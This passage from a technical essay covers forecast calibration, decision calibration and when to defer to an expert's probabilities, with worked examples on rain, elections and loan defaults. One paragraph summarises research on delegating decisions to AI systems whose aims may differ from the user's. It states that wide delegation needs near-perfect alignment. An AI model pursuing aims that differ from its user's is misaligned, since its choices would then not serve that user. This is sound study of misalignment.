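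The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a longer list of groups adds little. For a short, fixed list, 1/*ε*² examples are enough, because the learner can measure the frequency separately for every combination of memberships. But 20 overlapping groups can have more than a million combinations.

This measure of error also weights each group by its size. A group that makes up 1% of cases contributes at most 0.01, however wrong its estimates are. A forecaster could therefore meet a target of 0.01 while giving that group arbitrary estimates, so members of small groups should ask for a much stricter target.

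### One set of estimates for many users

A user with enough data could train a decision rule for their own payoffs instead of using a general-purpose forecast. Omniprediction guarantees that they would gain almost nothing by doing so. Estimates are an omnipredictor for a family of payoffs and a list of competing rules if, for every payoff in the family, acting on the estimates does about as well as the best rule on the list for that payoff. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 and found that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups provides this guarantee.

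The forecaster who says 50% for both regions is not an omnipredictor if the list contains the rule "protect only in the wet region". For the company with stalls in both regions, this rule costs 0.2 a day per stall, while trusting the forecast costs 0.3.

Omniprediction becomes much easier if the competing rules can use only the original estimates. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues study a common correction method called pool adjacent violators. It orders past cases by estimate and replaces the estimates with observed frequencies. Wherever the frequency falls as the estimate rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their combined frequency. They prove that one such correction works about as well for every proper scoring rule as the best order-preserving correction for that rule. Applied to the overconfident forecaster, it turns 0% into 10%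 and 100% into 90%, which gives the sorting forecaster's estimates. It doesn't help the stallholder in the dry region, because both regions received the same 50%.

### Calibration for one decision

A user with known payoffs can rely on a weaker condition than full calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposed decision calibration, which groups cases by the best action according to the estimates rather than by the estimates. When tents cost 20, the organiser has two groups, days with estimates above 20% and days with estimates below it. The estimates are decision calibrated for this organiser if the average estimate in each group matches the frequency of rain in that group.

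Suppose another forecaster also says 90% on the sorting forecaster's 50 days, but says 4% on 50 of the other 150 days and 13% on the remaining 100. It rains on 15 of the 4% days and none of the 13% days, so these estimates are badly miscalibrated and in the wrong order. But they average 10% over the 150 days, and it rains on 10% of those days. An organiser who trusts them goes without a tent on all 150 days and loses an average of 10 a day, which matches the expected loss calculated from the estimates.

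The guarantee doesn't cover people with other payoffs. If a tent costs 10, an organiser who trusts these estimates hires one on the 100 dry days and goes without on the 50 days that include all the rain. The organiser loses an average of 16.7 a day, compared with 10 for always hiring or never hiring.

Even at a price of 20, the organiser could have done better by hiring a tent whenever the forecaster said 4%, which would have cost 6.7 a day over the 150 days. But the organiser had no reason to suspect this from decision calibration alone. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, prove that trusting the estimates is still the best policy for a cautious user who knows only that they are decision calibrated. Such a user picks the rule with the highest worst-case average payoff across all the patterns of true frequencies that the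 guarantee allows. Trusting the estimates has the same average payoff under every allowed pattern, because the estimates are right on average across the cases that lead to each action. In one allowed pattern, every estimate is exactly right and no rule can beat trusting them, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

The number of groups to check equals the number of actions. A forecaster can serve several users by passing each user's checks. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* extends this to every user with at most a given number of actions. The data and computation needed depend on the number of actions, not on how many different estimates the forecaster gives.

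### When to discount an estimate

Kiyani and colleagues work out how a cautious user should depart from the estimates when the guarantees are weaker. Suppose the organiser knows only that forecasts between 10% and 30% are right on average, and that they average 18%. In the worst case, the chance of rain is 18% on all of those days, whatever the forecast. A cautious organiser who hears 25% should therefore act on 18% and not pay 20 for a tent. If the only guarantee is that the estimates are right on average over all days, the cautious organiser should ignore the daily estimates and act on the overall average.

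The researchers tested a cautious rule on two data sets, using predictions from a neural network trained to minimise squared error. Such training tends to leave errors that are uncorrelated with the estimates, which is a weak form of calibration. The rule had to choose among three staffing levels for a bike-sharing scheme, based on predicted demand, and among three levels of investment in Californian housing.

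| | Trusting the estimates | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bike sharing, worst case for trust | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary test data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for trust | 0.155 | 0.166 |

In the bike-sharing task, acting cautiously lowered the average payoff by about 2% on ordinary data and raised it by about 5% in the worst case. Kiyani and colleagues constructed the worst cases by changing the outcomes as much as the weak guarantee allowed, so the figures don't show how often caution would be needed.

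### Estimates that are nearly calibrated

Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so a user needs to know how much a small miscalibration can reduce their payoff. Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, which Gopalan and Hu explain in their survey, is the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose by trusting the estimates, compared with the best rule that uses only those estimates. It always lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error.

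The same expected calibration error can allow a large loss or a very small one. Suppose a forecaster always says 50% for an event that happens 55% of the time, an error of 0.05, and a user earns 1 for each correct call. The forecast makes both calls look equally good, so the user may settle on "no" and be right 45% of the time instead of 55%, an average loss of 0.10 per call. Suppose another forecaster's estimates are spread evenly from 5% to 100% and are all 5 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error is again 0.05, but no user can lose more than about 0.0026 per call on average. A user with a threshold of 50% goes wrong only when the estimate is between 50% and 55%, and the mistake loses them little because the true probability is close to the threshold.

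U-calibration, which Kleinberg, Leme and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an easier standard to meet. It compares trusting the forecasts only with taking the same action every time, for all bounded payoffs at once. The overconfident forecaster fails even this test, because an organiser would do better to hire a tent every day when it costs 5 than to trust the forecasts. The forecaster who says 50% for two regions passes, since a constant forecast already leads to the same action every day.

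Every decision problem corresponds to a proper scoring rule. Foster and Hart proved in 2026 that if the rule's penalties are bounded, the calibration score under it is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier calibration score. So if a forecaster's Brier calibration score shrinks to zero in the long run, their calibration score under the bounded rule that suits a user's decision does too. A Brier calibration score of 0.0001 may look negligible, but because of the square root it still allows losses of around 0.01. The result does not cover the logarithmic score, which has unbounded penalties.

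Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee this kind of calibration in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Without the randomness, someone who controlled the outcomes could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. With Hu and Wu's method, the total calibration decision loss over *T* days grows no faster than about √*T* log *T*, so the loss per day shrinks towards zero. No method can keep the total expected calibration error that low.

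### Improving on another forecaster

Scoring rules agree only on calibration. In Foster and Hart's "calibeating", a second forecaster hears the first one's estimates and improves on them by getting a Brier score at least as good as the first one's refinement score. This removes the penalty for the first forecaster's miscalibration and keeps their ability to tell cases apart.

Foster and Hart's counterexample has ten days, half of them wet. The first forecaster says 20% on five days and 80% on the other five. The second says 50% on six days, 100% on two and 0% on two. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, and so calibeats the first. But under the spherical scoring rule, the second does slightly worse, 0.1757 against 0.1754. A user with a threshold of 50% would also prefer the first forecaster, whose estimates lead to two wrong decisions in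 ten days rather than three.

"Proper calibeating" means achieving this under every bounded proper rule at once. Foster and Hart show that the second forecaster can do so by sorting days by both forecasters' estimates together and calibeating that finer grouping. A simpler method is to report how often it has rained so far on days when the first forecaster gave the same estimate as today. This works for every rule whose penalties change gradually with the estimate, but it can fail for a user with a fixed threshold. Suppose the first forecaster always gives the same estimate and dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one. The frequency so far is exactly 50% before each later dry day and below 50% before each wet one. Someone who prepares for rain at 50% or more is then wrong every day after the first, whereas preparing every day would have been right half the time.

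### Why a little noise can help

Small differences around a threshold also make calibration hard to measure. Imagine two equally common kinds of day, one always wet and one always dry. A forecaster who says 50% for both is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster instead says 49.999% for the wet days and 50.001% for the dry ones, the expected calibration error jumps to about 0.5. A user with a threshold of 50% goes from being right half the time to being wrong every day.

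In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite sample is enough to estimate calibration decision loss in general. If a forecaster rarely gives the same estimate twice, there is no group of equal estimates in which to count how often the event happened. Estimation becomes feasible if the comparison includes only corrections that preserve the order of the estimates, such as lowering all the high ones.

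Smooth calibration avoids the jump. It multiplies each residual by a weight between −1 and 1 that may change only gradually with the estimate, then averages the results. The smooth calibration error is the largest average, ignoring sign, that any such weights can produce. In the example it is about 0.000005, because weights that change gradually are nearly equal at 49.999% and 50.001%. The error is small whenever a small change would make the estimates perfectly calibrated, and it can be measured from a reasonable number of cases.

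The user who is wrong every day shows that a low smooth calibration error doesn't by itself make the estimates safe to act on. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends a remedy, which is to add a small random number to each estimate before acting. With noise of up to 0.2 percentage points in either direction, the user in the example prepares for rain on about half of the days of each kind. They are then wrong about half the time, as they would be with the calibrated forecast of 50%.

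The noise should be large enough to protect the user from tiny differences between estimates but small enough to preserve useful ones. A good choice is roughly the square root of the smooth calibration error. Someone who trusts the noisy estimates then loses at most a constant times that square root, compared with using the nearest perfectly calibrated forecast. The new theorem extends the comparison to uncalibrated forecasts, and to any correction of them, provided those forecasts also receive noise.

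### Outcomes with many answers

All of this concerns one yes-or-no question at a time. If the expert gives estimates for several questions together, full calibration requires that, across all the occasions when the expert gives a particular list of probabilities, each event happens as often as its probability in the list. Each list is used much less often than a single estimate would be. An expert who rounds to the nearest 10% has 11 possible estimates for one Senate race, 1,331 possible lists for three races and about 46,000 trillion for sixteen. With sixteen races, almost no list would ever occur twice, so nobody could check whether its probabilities were calibrated.

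Repeating the historical frequencies would still be an easy way to be calibrated. But Kiyani and colleagues note that calibrating informative estimates without making them less accurate takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of entries in the list. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) similarly calls multicalibration practically infeasible for questions with more than a few possible answers.

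Sixteen calibrated probabilities would not be enough for the company that must plan for a change of majority, because sixteen races have 65,536 combinations of results. Decision calibration reduces the number of checks to two, one for the elections in which the company would plan for a change if it acted on the estimates and one for the rest. But the expert must still provide a joint estimate, or at least a probability that the majority will change. Since Senate elections take place only every two years, even two checks would take decades.

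## Why accuracy on every single question does not justify every decision

Suppose an expert gives a joint estimate for all sixteen Senate races, and a company expects it to be more accurate than its own on every yes-or-no question about them. These include questions about combinations, such as whether the Democrats will win both Ohio and Iowa. If a decision depends only on whether the majority will change, the company can safely use the expert's probability. But if the payoff varies with the number of seats each party wins, the company may do worse by following the expert than by using its own probabilities.

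The explanation comes from a theory of deference in *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), which describes how your own probabilities must relate to an expert's before you should want to use the expert's to make your decisions. You don't yet know what the expert will say, so you also assign probabilities to the estimates they might give. Every theorem in this section is about what you expect of the expert, not what a track record has shown, so a person with poor judgement can satisfy all the conditions for trusting a bad expert.

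### Experts who doubt themselves

The most popular rule of deference is Reflection: when you learn the expert's probabilities, you adopt them as your own. Nobody can follow this rule while thinking that the expert might be unsure of being the expert. Suppose your expert is whichever of two forecasters, Ada and Ben, is better informed, but you don't know which one that is. Ada gives a 70% probability that she is better informed, and Ben gives 60% that he is. If you learn that the expert's probabilities are Ada's, you become certain that Ada is the expert. Yet Reflection requires you to adopt her probabilities, including her 70% for being the expert herself.

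Several philosophers have therefore proposed New Reflection, a rule under which you adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning what you have just learned. Once Ada learns that she is the expert, she is certain of it too, and the conflict disappears.

But New Reflection puts almost no limit on what the expert thinks before learning who the expert is. Suppose instead that Ada gives an 80% probability that Ben is the better informed, and Ben gives 80% that Ada is. You think the two are equally likely. Whichever of them is the expert gives only a 20% probability to being the expert. You still satisfy New Reflection, because anyone who learned who the expert was would be certain of it. But if the expert bets 1 at even odds on who is better informed, they will bet on the other person and always lose, whereas you would break even on average by betting on Ada. Dorst and colleagues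 call someone like this an anti-expert.

### Letting the expert decide

Their alternative, which they call Value, is based on decisions. You value an expert if, for every possible set of options, you expect at least as high a payoff from letting the expert choose as from any option you could pick now. The expert chooses using your payoffs but their own probabilities. The anti-expert fails this condition because of the losing bets.

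Value allows the expert to doubt that they are the expert. Suppose Ada is 90% sure that she is the expert, Ben is 80% sure that he is, and you give each a 50% chance. Whichever of them is the expert is closer to the truth than you are, so you would gladly let the expert bet for you, even though you couldn't follow Reflection. If you are sure that the expert has no such doubts, Value and Reflection are equivalent.

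If you plan to adopt probabilities that you don't value, someone can also offer you two bets, one before the change and one after. Each looks acceptable at the time, but together they lose you money whatever happens.

Value covers every possible decision, so nobody can check it one decision at a time. Dorst and colleagues looked for a condition on the probabilities that would guarantee Value.

### Trust in single propositions

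The simplest candidate is Simple Trust. For every proposition *q* and every threshold *t*,

your probability of *q*, given that the expert's probability of *q* is at least *t*, is at least *t*.

If you learn that the expert's probability of rain is at least 70%, for example, your own becomes at least 70%. The same rule applied to "no rain" means that if you learn the expert's probability of rain is at most 30%, yours becomes at most 30%.

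In *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, Levinstein (2023) proves that you have Simple Trust in an expert about a proposition exactly when you expect the expert's probability to score at least as well as yours under every strictly proper scoring rule.

The proof relies on the fact that a proper score averages people's losses over different thresholds for acting. Suppose your own probability of rain is 40% and the threshold is 60%. You would do nothing based on your own probability, but if you used the expert's, you would act whenever it was 60% or more. Switching to the expert's probability helps on average if you think rain is at least 60% likely in those cases, which Simple Trust guarantees. The same argument works at every threshold, so it works for any weighted average of them. If Simple Trust fails at some threshold, it also fails over a small range around it, and your own probability will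 have a better expected score under a scoring rule that puts nearly all its weight on that range.

You can expect an expert to score at least as well as you on every question under one proper scoring rule, and still expect to lose money by letting them decide for you. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, A, B and C, to which you give 40%, 10% and 50%. If A or B is true, the expert gives them 90%, 10% and 0%. If C is true, the expert's probabilities are the same as yours. You expect the expert to have a better (lower) Brier score than you on A (0.165 against 0.24) and on C (0.125 against 0.25), and an equal one on B. But if you heard the expert give A 90%, you would give it only 80%. Suppose the expert decides for you whether to buy a ticket that costs 85 and pays 100 if A is true. There is a 50% chance by your estimate that they will buy it, and you expect to lose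 5 if they do.

A better expected squared error on every numerical quantity, not just every proposition, does not guarantee Simple Trust. In another of the paper's examples, you give A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. The expert gives them 60%, 20% and 20% if A is true, and otherwise is certain of the truth. You expect the expert's estimate of any quantity to have a squared error no larger than yours. Yet the expert always gives "B or C" a probability of at least 40%, while you give it 20%. The expert would therefore always pay 30 for a ticket that pays 100 if B or C is true, even though you expect it to return only 20.

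### A bet that the expert should decline

Simple Trust covers any choice whose payoff depends on a single proposition. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson found the following example by computer, and it shows that Simple Trust doesn't cover choices whose payoff depends on more than one. Exactly one of A, B and C is true, and you can accept a bet that pays 29 if A is true but loses 3 if B is true or 13 if C is true. If you decline, you get nothing.

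| | A | B | C | Estimate of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Your probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's probabilities if A is true | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's probabilities if B is true | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert's probabilities if C is true | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

You have Simple Trust in this expert. For example, if the expert gives proposition A a probability of at least 0.45, A must be true. If the expert gives it at least 0.30, either A or C is true, and your probability of A rises to 0.17/0.44, or about 0.39, which is above 0.30. The expert always gives A at least 0.15, so learning this doesn't change your probability of 0.17, which is already above 0.15. The other propositions pass the same test.

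You also expect the expert to be far more accurate than you. By your probabilities, the expected Brier scores are:

| Proposition | Expert | You |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.088 | 0.141 |
| B | 0.055 | 0.246 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.197 |

"A or B", "A or C" and "B or C" are the opposites of these propositions and have the same scores. The only other yes-or-no questions are ones with a certain answer.

Yet the expert accepts the bet whichever possibility is true, because the expert's estimate of its expected value is always positive. You expect the bet to lose 0.26, so you would rather decline it than let the expert decide. This loss is small compared with the payoffs, but over a thousand separate bets like this one, the expected loss is 260.

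To see how the expert can be so accurate and still get this wrong, average the expert's three possible probabilities for each proposition, using your own probabilities as weights. You expect the expert to give A about 0.24, B about 0.44 and C about 0.32. Compared with your own probabilities, these are higher by 0.07 for A, lower by 0.12 for B and higher by 0.05 for C. Simple Trust allows each of these differences. The bet multiplies them by its payoffs and adds them up:

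29 × 0.0715 + (−3) × (−0.124) + (−13) × 0.0525 ≈ 2.07 + 0.37 − 0.68 ≈ 1.76.

On average, you expect the expert's estimate of the bet to be 1.76 higher than yours, at 1.50 instead of −0.26. The higher probability of A raises the estimate a lot because the payoff there is large, and the lower probability of B raises it slightly further. The higher probability of C lowers it, but by less than the other two raise it. A bet on a single proposition can't combine the differences this way because it has only two payoffs for the three possibilities.

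The expert's probabilities are still very useful. They differ in each case, so if you could hear them before choosing, you would know which possibility was true. You would accept the bet only if it was A, for an expected gain of 4.93.

Before this example was known, Dorst had proposed a stronger rule, called Trust, which also covers conditional probabilities. If you learn that *p* is true and that the expert's probability of *q* given *p* is at least *t*, your probability of *q* becomes at least *t*. Dorst proved that Value implies Trust and that the two are equivalent in an important class of cases, and he conjectured that they always are. But you have Trust in this expert too. For example, the expert's probability of A given that B is false is either 0.33 or 0.5, and it is 0.5 only if A or B is true. If you learn only that B is false, your probability of A is 0.39, which is above 0.33.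 If you also learn that the expert's conditional probability is at least 0.5, you become certain of A.

Gallow (2023) proves in *Local and global deference* that agreeing with the expert exactly on each proposition, instead of only above and below thresholds, almost always means adopting the expert's entire set of probabilities, as Reflection requires. The exceptions all resemble a case that Gaifman published in 1988. The expert is split 50–50 between A and B if A is true, between B and C if B is true, and between C and A if C is true. You give each possibility a probability of one third. If you learn that the expert gives A 50%, you know that A or C is true, so you give A 50% too. The same happens for every other proposition.

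A bet can exploit even this expert. Suppose it loses 1 if A is true, pays 2 if B is true and loses 3 if C is true. The expert estimates the bet's value at 0.5 when A is true, −0.5 when B is true and −2 when C is true, so the expert accepts only when A is true, and loses 1. Gallow argues that such cases are too fragile to matter. If you add an unrelated coin toss, so that A with heads and A with tails are separate possibilities, you can no longer match the expert exactly on every proposition. The failures of Simple Trust do not depend on such an exact match.

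### Trust in every quantity

The condition that guarantees Value is Total Trust, which extends Simple Trust from propositions to quantities. A quantity is anything that has a number in each possible case, such as inches of rain, seats won or the payoff of a bet. An estimate of it is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

your estimate of *X*, given that the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, is at least *t*.

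Simple Trust is the special case of Total Trust in which *X* is 1 if a proposition is true and 0 if it is false. In the example with the bet, Total Trust fails for *X* = the payoff and *t* = 0, because you already know that the expert's estimate will be above zero, and yours is −0.26.

Dorst and colleagues prove that you value an expert if and only if you have Total Trust in them. One direction of the proof shows that whenever Total Trust fails, there is a decision you would not want to leave to the expert. Suppose that if you learned the expert's estimate of some quantity was at least 10, your own would be only 8. Suppose also that the expert could choose for you between that quantity and a fixed sum just under 10. If the sum is close enough to 10, the expert picks the quantity only when their estimate is at least 10. In those cases you expect it to be worth 8, so you would rather take the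 fixed sum every time than let the expert choose.

The other direction starts from a decision in which you expect some option to do better than whatever the expert chooses. This means you give a positive estimate to the difference between that option's value and the value of the expert's choice. If the expert would never give this difference a positive estimate, Total Trust fails immediately.

Otherwise, let *O* be the fixed option with the largest estimated gain over the expert's choice, across all the options and all the probabilities the expert might have. Anyone who estimates the gain from *O* to be this large must also think *O* is the best option, since a better one would have a larger estimated gain. So whenever the expert's estimate reaches this maximum, the expert chooses *O*, and the true gain is zero. If you learned that the expert's estimate was that high, you would know that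 the true gain was zero, and Total Trust would fail. The full proof also covers experts who think two options are equally good.

A similar theorem covers accuracy. You have Total Trust in an expert about a quantity if and only if you expect the expert's estimate of it to score at least as well as yours under every strictly proper rule for estimates. The proof again divides the score into parts, one for each threshold. Each part depends on whether the estimate and the true value fall on the same side of the threshold and, if they don't, on how far the true value is from the threshold.

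The bet shows why you need to expect the expert to score better under every rule. Under squared error, you expect the expert to do better even on the bet's payoff, with an average error of 139 against your 194, because the expert's estimate is much closer than yours when the bet pays 29. But squared error gives equal weight to every threshold, and to accept or decline the bet you only need to know whether its payoff is above zero. Dorst and colleagues construct a proper rule that gives thresholds between −0.1 and 0.1 a thousand times as much weight as others. Under that rule, where lower scores are better, you expect to score 1.082 and the expert to score 1.107.

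Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a more direct proof that uses a single score for all bets. The score counts an error when someone's probabilities favour a losing bet or reject a winning one, and the size of the error is the amount lost or missed. When you compare your expected score with the expert's, the bets on which you both agree cancel out. Under Total Trust, you expect the expert to do at least as well as you on each remaining bet. If Total Trust fails for one bet, it also fails for slightly different bets, and you will expect to beat the expert on a score that gives those bets enough weight.

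### Which experts meet the condition

Dorst and colleagues also work out the conditions an expert's probabilities must meet for anyone to have Total Trust in them. One is that your probabilities must be a weighted average of the sets of probabilities the expert might have. The bet example fails this condition because no average of three positive estimates can equal your estimate of −0.26.

The expert's self-doubt must also meet a condition. Each set of probabilities the expert might have must be an average of the other possible sets and the set the expert would hold after learning that their own was the right one. For example, Ada's opinion can be an average of Ben's opinion and the opinion she would hold if she had no doubts about her own expertise.

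A small change in an expert's probabilities can break this condition. Suppose you give A, B and C equal probabilities. The expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25% if A is true, about 31%, 50% and 19% if B is true, and 25%, 25% and 50% if C is true. You have Total Trust in this expert. Now change the probabilities given when B is true to 37.5%, 50% and 12.5%, and offer a bet that pays 5 if A is true, loses 1 if B is true and loses 10 if C is true. The original expert always declines. The altered expert accepts only when B is true, and so loses 1. The altered expert still passes Simple Trust, so a comparison on single propositions would not have revealed the problem.

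Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that Total Trust rarely holds in practice. The theorem also assumes that the expert chooses according to your payoffs. Herrmann and colleagues consider delegating to AI systems whose aims may differ from the user's. They show that, under certain assumptions, wanting to delegate every decision requires near-perfect alignment, meaning that if you learned the system's beliefs and aims, you would have to share its preferences. Delegating particular kinds of decision requires much less alignment.

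### Trust limited to one subject

People usually defer to an expert only on one subject, such as the weather. You can restrict Total Trust to quantities that depend only on the answer to a particular question, and Value to decisions whose payoffs depend only on that answer. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference.

Local trust leaves room for disagreement even with experts who have no doubts about themselves. *Local Trust*, an online article based on the paper, describes a rain forecaster who only ever gives four probabilities:

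| Her probability of rain | How often she gives it | Your probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Your probability of rain is 40% before you hear her estimate. If you learn only that her estimate is at least 75%, which leaves open that it is 100%, your probability becomes exactly 75%. For every other threshold too, learning that her estimate is at least that high makes your probability at least that high, so you have Simple Trust in her about rain. But if you learn that her estimate is exactly 75%, your probability becomes 70%, which violates Reflection.

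Consider the organiser from earlier sections, who loses 100 if it rains without a tent. The table compares three ways of deciding whether to hire one:

| Probabilities used | Brier score | Expected daily loss, tent at 20 | Expected daily loss, tent at 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your 40% every day | 0.240 | 20 | 40 |
| The forecaster's | 0.146 | 16 | 38.8 |
| Yours after hearing hers | 0.145 | 16 | 38.1 |

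When a tent costs 72, the forecaster hires one whenever she says 75%, although you think the probability of rain on those days is only 70%. This costs you 2 each time. But she also hires one whenever she says 100%, which saves you 28 each time. Those days are five times rarer, but the savings outweigh the losses. If you have to choose in advance between her probabilities and your constant 40%, you should choose hers. If you can hear her forecast first, you do better still by hiring only when she says 100%.

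In an extreme example from Herrmann and colleagues, your probability of rain is 50%, and an expert will say either 60% or 40%. You think the expert is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if they say 60% and certainly stay dry if they say 40%. You should let this expert decide on any bet about rain, since their estimate always moves from your 50% in the right direction. But the expert will never buy a ticket that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it rains, whereas you would buy it after hearing 60%.

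Local Total Trust on every yes-or-no question is equivalent to Simple Trust. It justifies relying on the expert for any decision that depends on just one of these questions, however many options the decision has. For example, as the probability of rain rises from 0 to 1, the best option changes at a series of thresholds, and Simple Trust ensures that you expect to gain from the expert's judgement at each of them.

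Dorst and colleagues conjectured that local Total Trust and local Value are still equivalent for questions with more answers. They proved that Value implies Total Trust but left open whether Total Trust implies Value. An example with three answers shows that it does not.

Suppose you think A, B and C are equally likely. In 60% of cases, the expert rules out one answer and gives the others 50% each, and you agree. In the other 40%, the expert gives one answer 34% and the others 33% each. You think the answer with 34% is then always false and the other two are equally likely. Each answer is equally likely to be the one the expert rules out, and equally likely to be the one that gets 34%.

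We can check local Total Trust by considering any bet on the answer. Whatever the expert says, you exclude one answer and divide your probability equally between the other two, so your estimate of the bet takes one of three values. If the payoffs for A, B and C add up to zero, so do these three estimates, and the positive ones balance the negative ones. The expert rules out each answer 20% of the time, and in those cases agrees with you and accepts only bets you think are good. The near-even cases happen about 13% of the time for each answer, and in those the expert may accept bets you think are bad. Since the near-even cases are less common, you still expect to gain overall.

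If the payoffs add up to more than zero, the gains exceed the losses by even more. If they add up to less than zero, the expert accepts the bet in a near-even case only when the total is tiny compared with the payoffs, and the gains are still larger. A fixed price for the bet lowers all three payoffs equally, so the argument covers every threshold. Reversing the payoffs shows that you also expect to be right to decline the bets the expert declines.

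Suppose you win a prize of 100 if the right answer is named. In the 60% of cases where the expert has ruled out an answer, they name one of the other two and are right half the time. In the near-even cases, they name the answer they gave 34% and are always wrong. You therefore win 30 on average if you let the expert choose, but 33.3 if you name A every time.

Local Total Trust guarantees only that you would let the expert choose between any two options. This decision has three, and in the near-even cases the expert slightly prefers the one answer you think is false. If you could hear the expert's probabilities before naming an answer yourself, you would be right half the time in every case and expect to win 50.

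## What correlated errors do to decisions that depend on many questions

Suppose a lender earns 6 on each repaid loan and loses 60 on each default. Lending is worthwhile if the chance of default is below 6/66, or about 9%. The lender has 100 applicants, and an expert gives each a 5% chance of default. The lender suspects that if the expert is wrong about one applicant, the expert is probably wrong about the others in the same direction.

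If the lender cares only about the average total profit, this is no reason to stop trusting the expert. Write *a*ᵢ for the choice on question *i*, *y*ᵢ for the answer and *u*ᵢ for the payoff. However the answers and the expert's errors depend on each other,

E[*u*₁(*a*₁, *y*₁) + … + *u*ₙ(*a*ₙ, *y*ₙ)] = E[*u*₁(*a*₁, *y*₁)] + … + E[*u*ₙ(*a*ₙ, *y*ₙ)].

If you expect each term on the right to be at least as large when the expert chooses as when you choose, you must expect the same of the total.

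Simple Trust on each question guarantees this for every term, so it is enough for any set of separable decisions, and the lender doesn't need a joint estimate. The decisions are no longer separable if the lender has money for only 40 loans, because approving one applicant then means refusing another, and each choice depends on several estimates.

### How correlation spreads out the total

Correlation does change how far the total can fall from its average. If *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ are the payoffs of the separate decisions, the variance of their total is

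Var(*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ) = Σ Var(*X*ᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. If every payoff has variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, this equals *nσ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). With 100 decisions, a correlation of only 0.01 almost doubles the variance. With 1,000 decisions, it makes the variance eleven times as large.

The lender's 100 loans might each have a 5% chance of default, independently of the others. Alternatively, there might be a 10% chance of a recession, with each loan having a 32% chance of default in a recession and a 2% chance otherwise. In this second case, defaults are independent once we know whether there is a recession. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05, so the expert's estimate of 5% is equally good in both cases.

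| | Independent defaults | Possible recession |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given loan defaults | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that two given loans both default | 0.25% | 1.06% |
| Average number of defaults | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the number | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| Chance of 2 defaults or fewer | 12% | 61% |
| Chance of 15 defaults or more | 0.014% | 10.0% |
| Average profit | 270 | 270 |

If the lender has 350 in reserve, it can survive 14 defaults, which cost it 324, but 15 would cost it 390 and bankrupt it. The chance of bankruptcy is about 1 in 7,400 if defaults are independent and 1 in 10 if there may be a recession. Over ten such years, each independent of the others and starting with the same reserve, the lender's chance of survival is 99.9% with independent defaults and 35% with a possible recession.

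Making more loans of the same kind hardly helps if a recession could affect them all. Going from 100 loans to 1,000 lowers the standard deviation of the share that default only from 9.2 to 9.0 percentage points, because about 32% of the loans will default in a recession however many there are. If the loans were independent, the standard deviation would fall from 2.2 to 0.7 points.

Correlation can also raise the chance of reaching an ambitious target. A manager who gets a bonus for a profit of at least 450 needs two defaults or fewer. The possible recession raises the chance of two defaults or fewer from 12% to 61%, because most years are now better than average. The owners may gain too, if they can lose no more than their 350 and creditors bear any further losses. The owners' average profit is then about 386 instead of 270, and the creditors lose an average of 116.

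The same thing happens when several advisers vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models AI agents whose errors have a common cause. Raising the correlation leaves each agent's average error rate unchanged but makes the rate vary more with the common cause. If three agents each miss a fault 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. With perfectly correlated errors, that rises to 10%, so consulting three agents is no better than consulting one.

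In the loan example, a mistake in the expert's reasoning could have the same effect as the recession. Suppose the expert gives every loan a 5% chance of default because of an assumption about local employers. You think there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and that better use of the evidence would support 32% for every loan. Otherwise it would support 2%. The expert's estimates are either 27 percentage points too low for every loan or 3 points too high, and the expected error is zero. Your probabilities for the number of defaults are the same as with the possible recession, so your risk of bankruptcy is also 10%. Correlated errors are therefore dangerous for the same reason as correlated outcomes, even if the defaults would be independent for someone who knew the right probabilities.

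### One payoff that depends on several answers

The lender can't work out the probability of bankruptcy by looking at one loan at a time, because bankruptcy depends on the number of defaults. The same problem arises with any payoff that depends on a combination of answers. Even a single question with three possible answers can cause it, as in the earlier bet that the expert should have declined.

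Suppose you know only the separate probabilities of two events, *p* and *q*. The probability that both happen can't be higher than the smaller of the two. It also can't be lower than *p* + *q* − 1, because the chance that at least one event happens is *p* + *q* minus the chance of both, and this can't exceed 1. So

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

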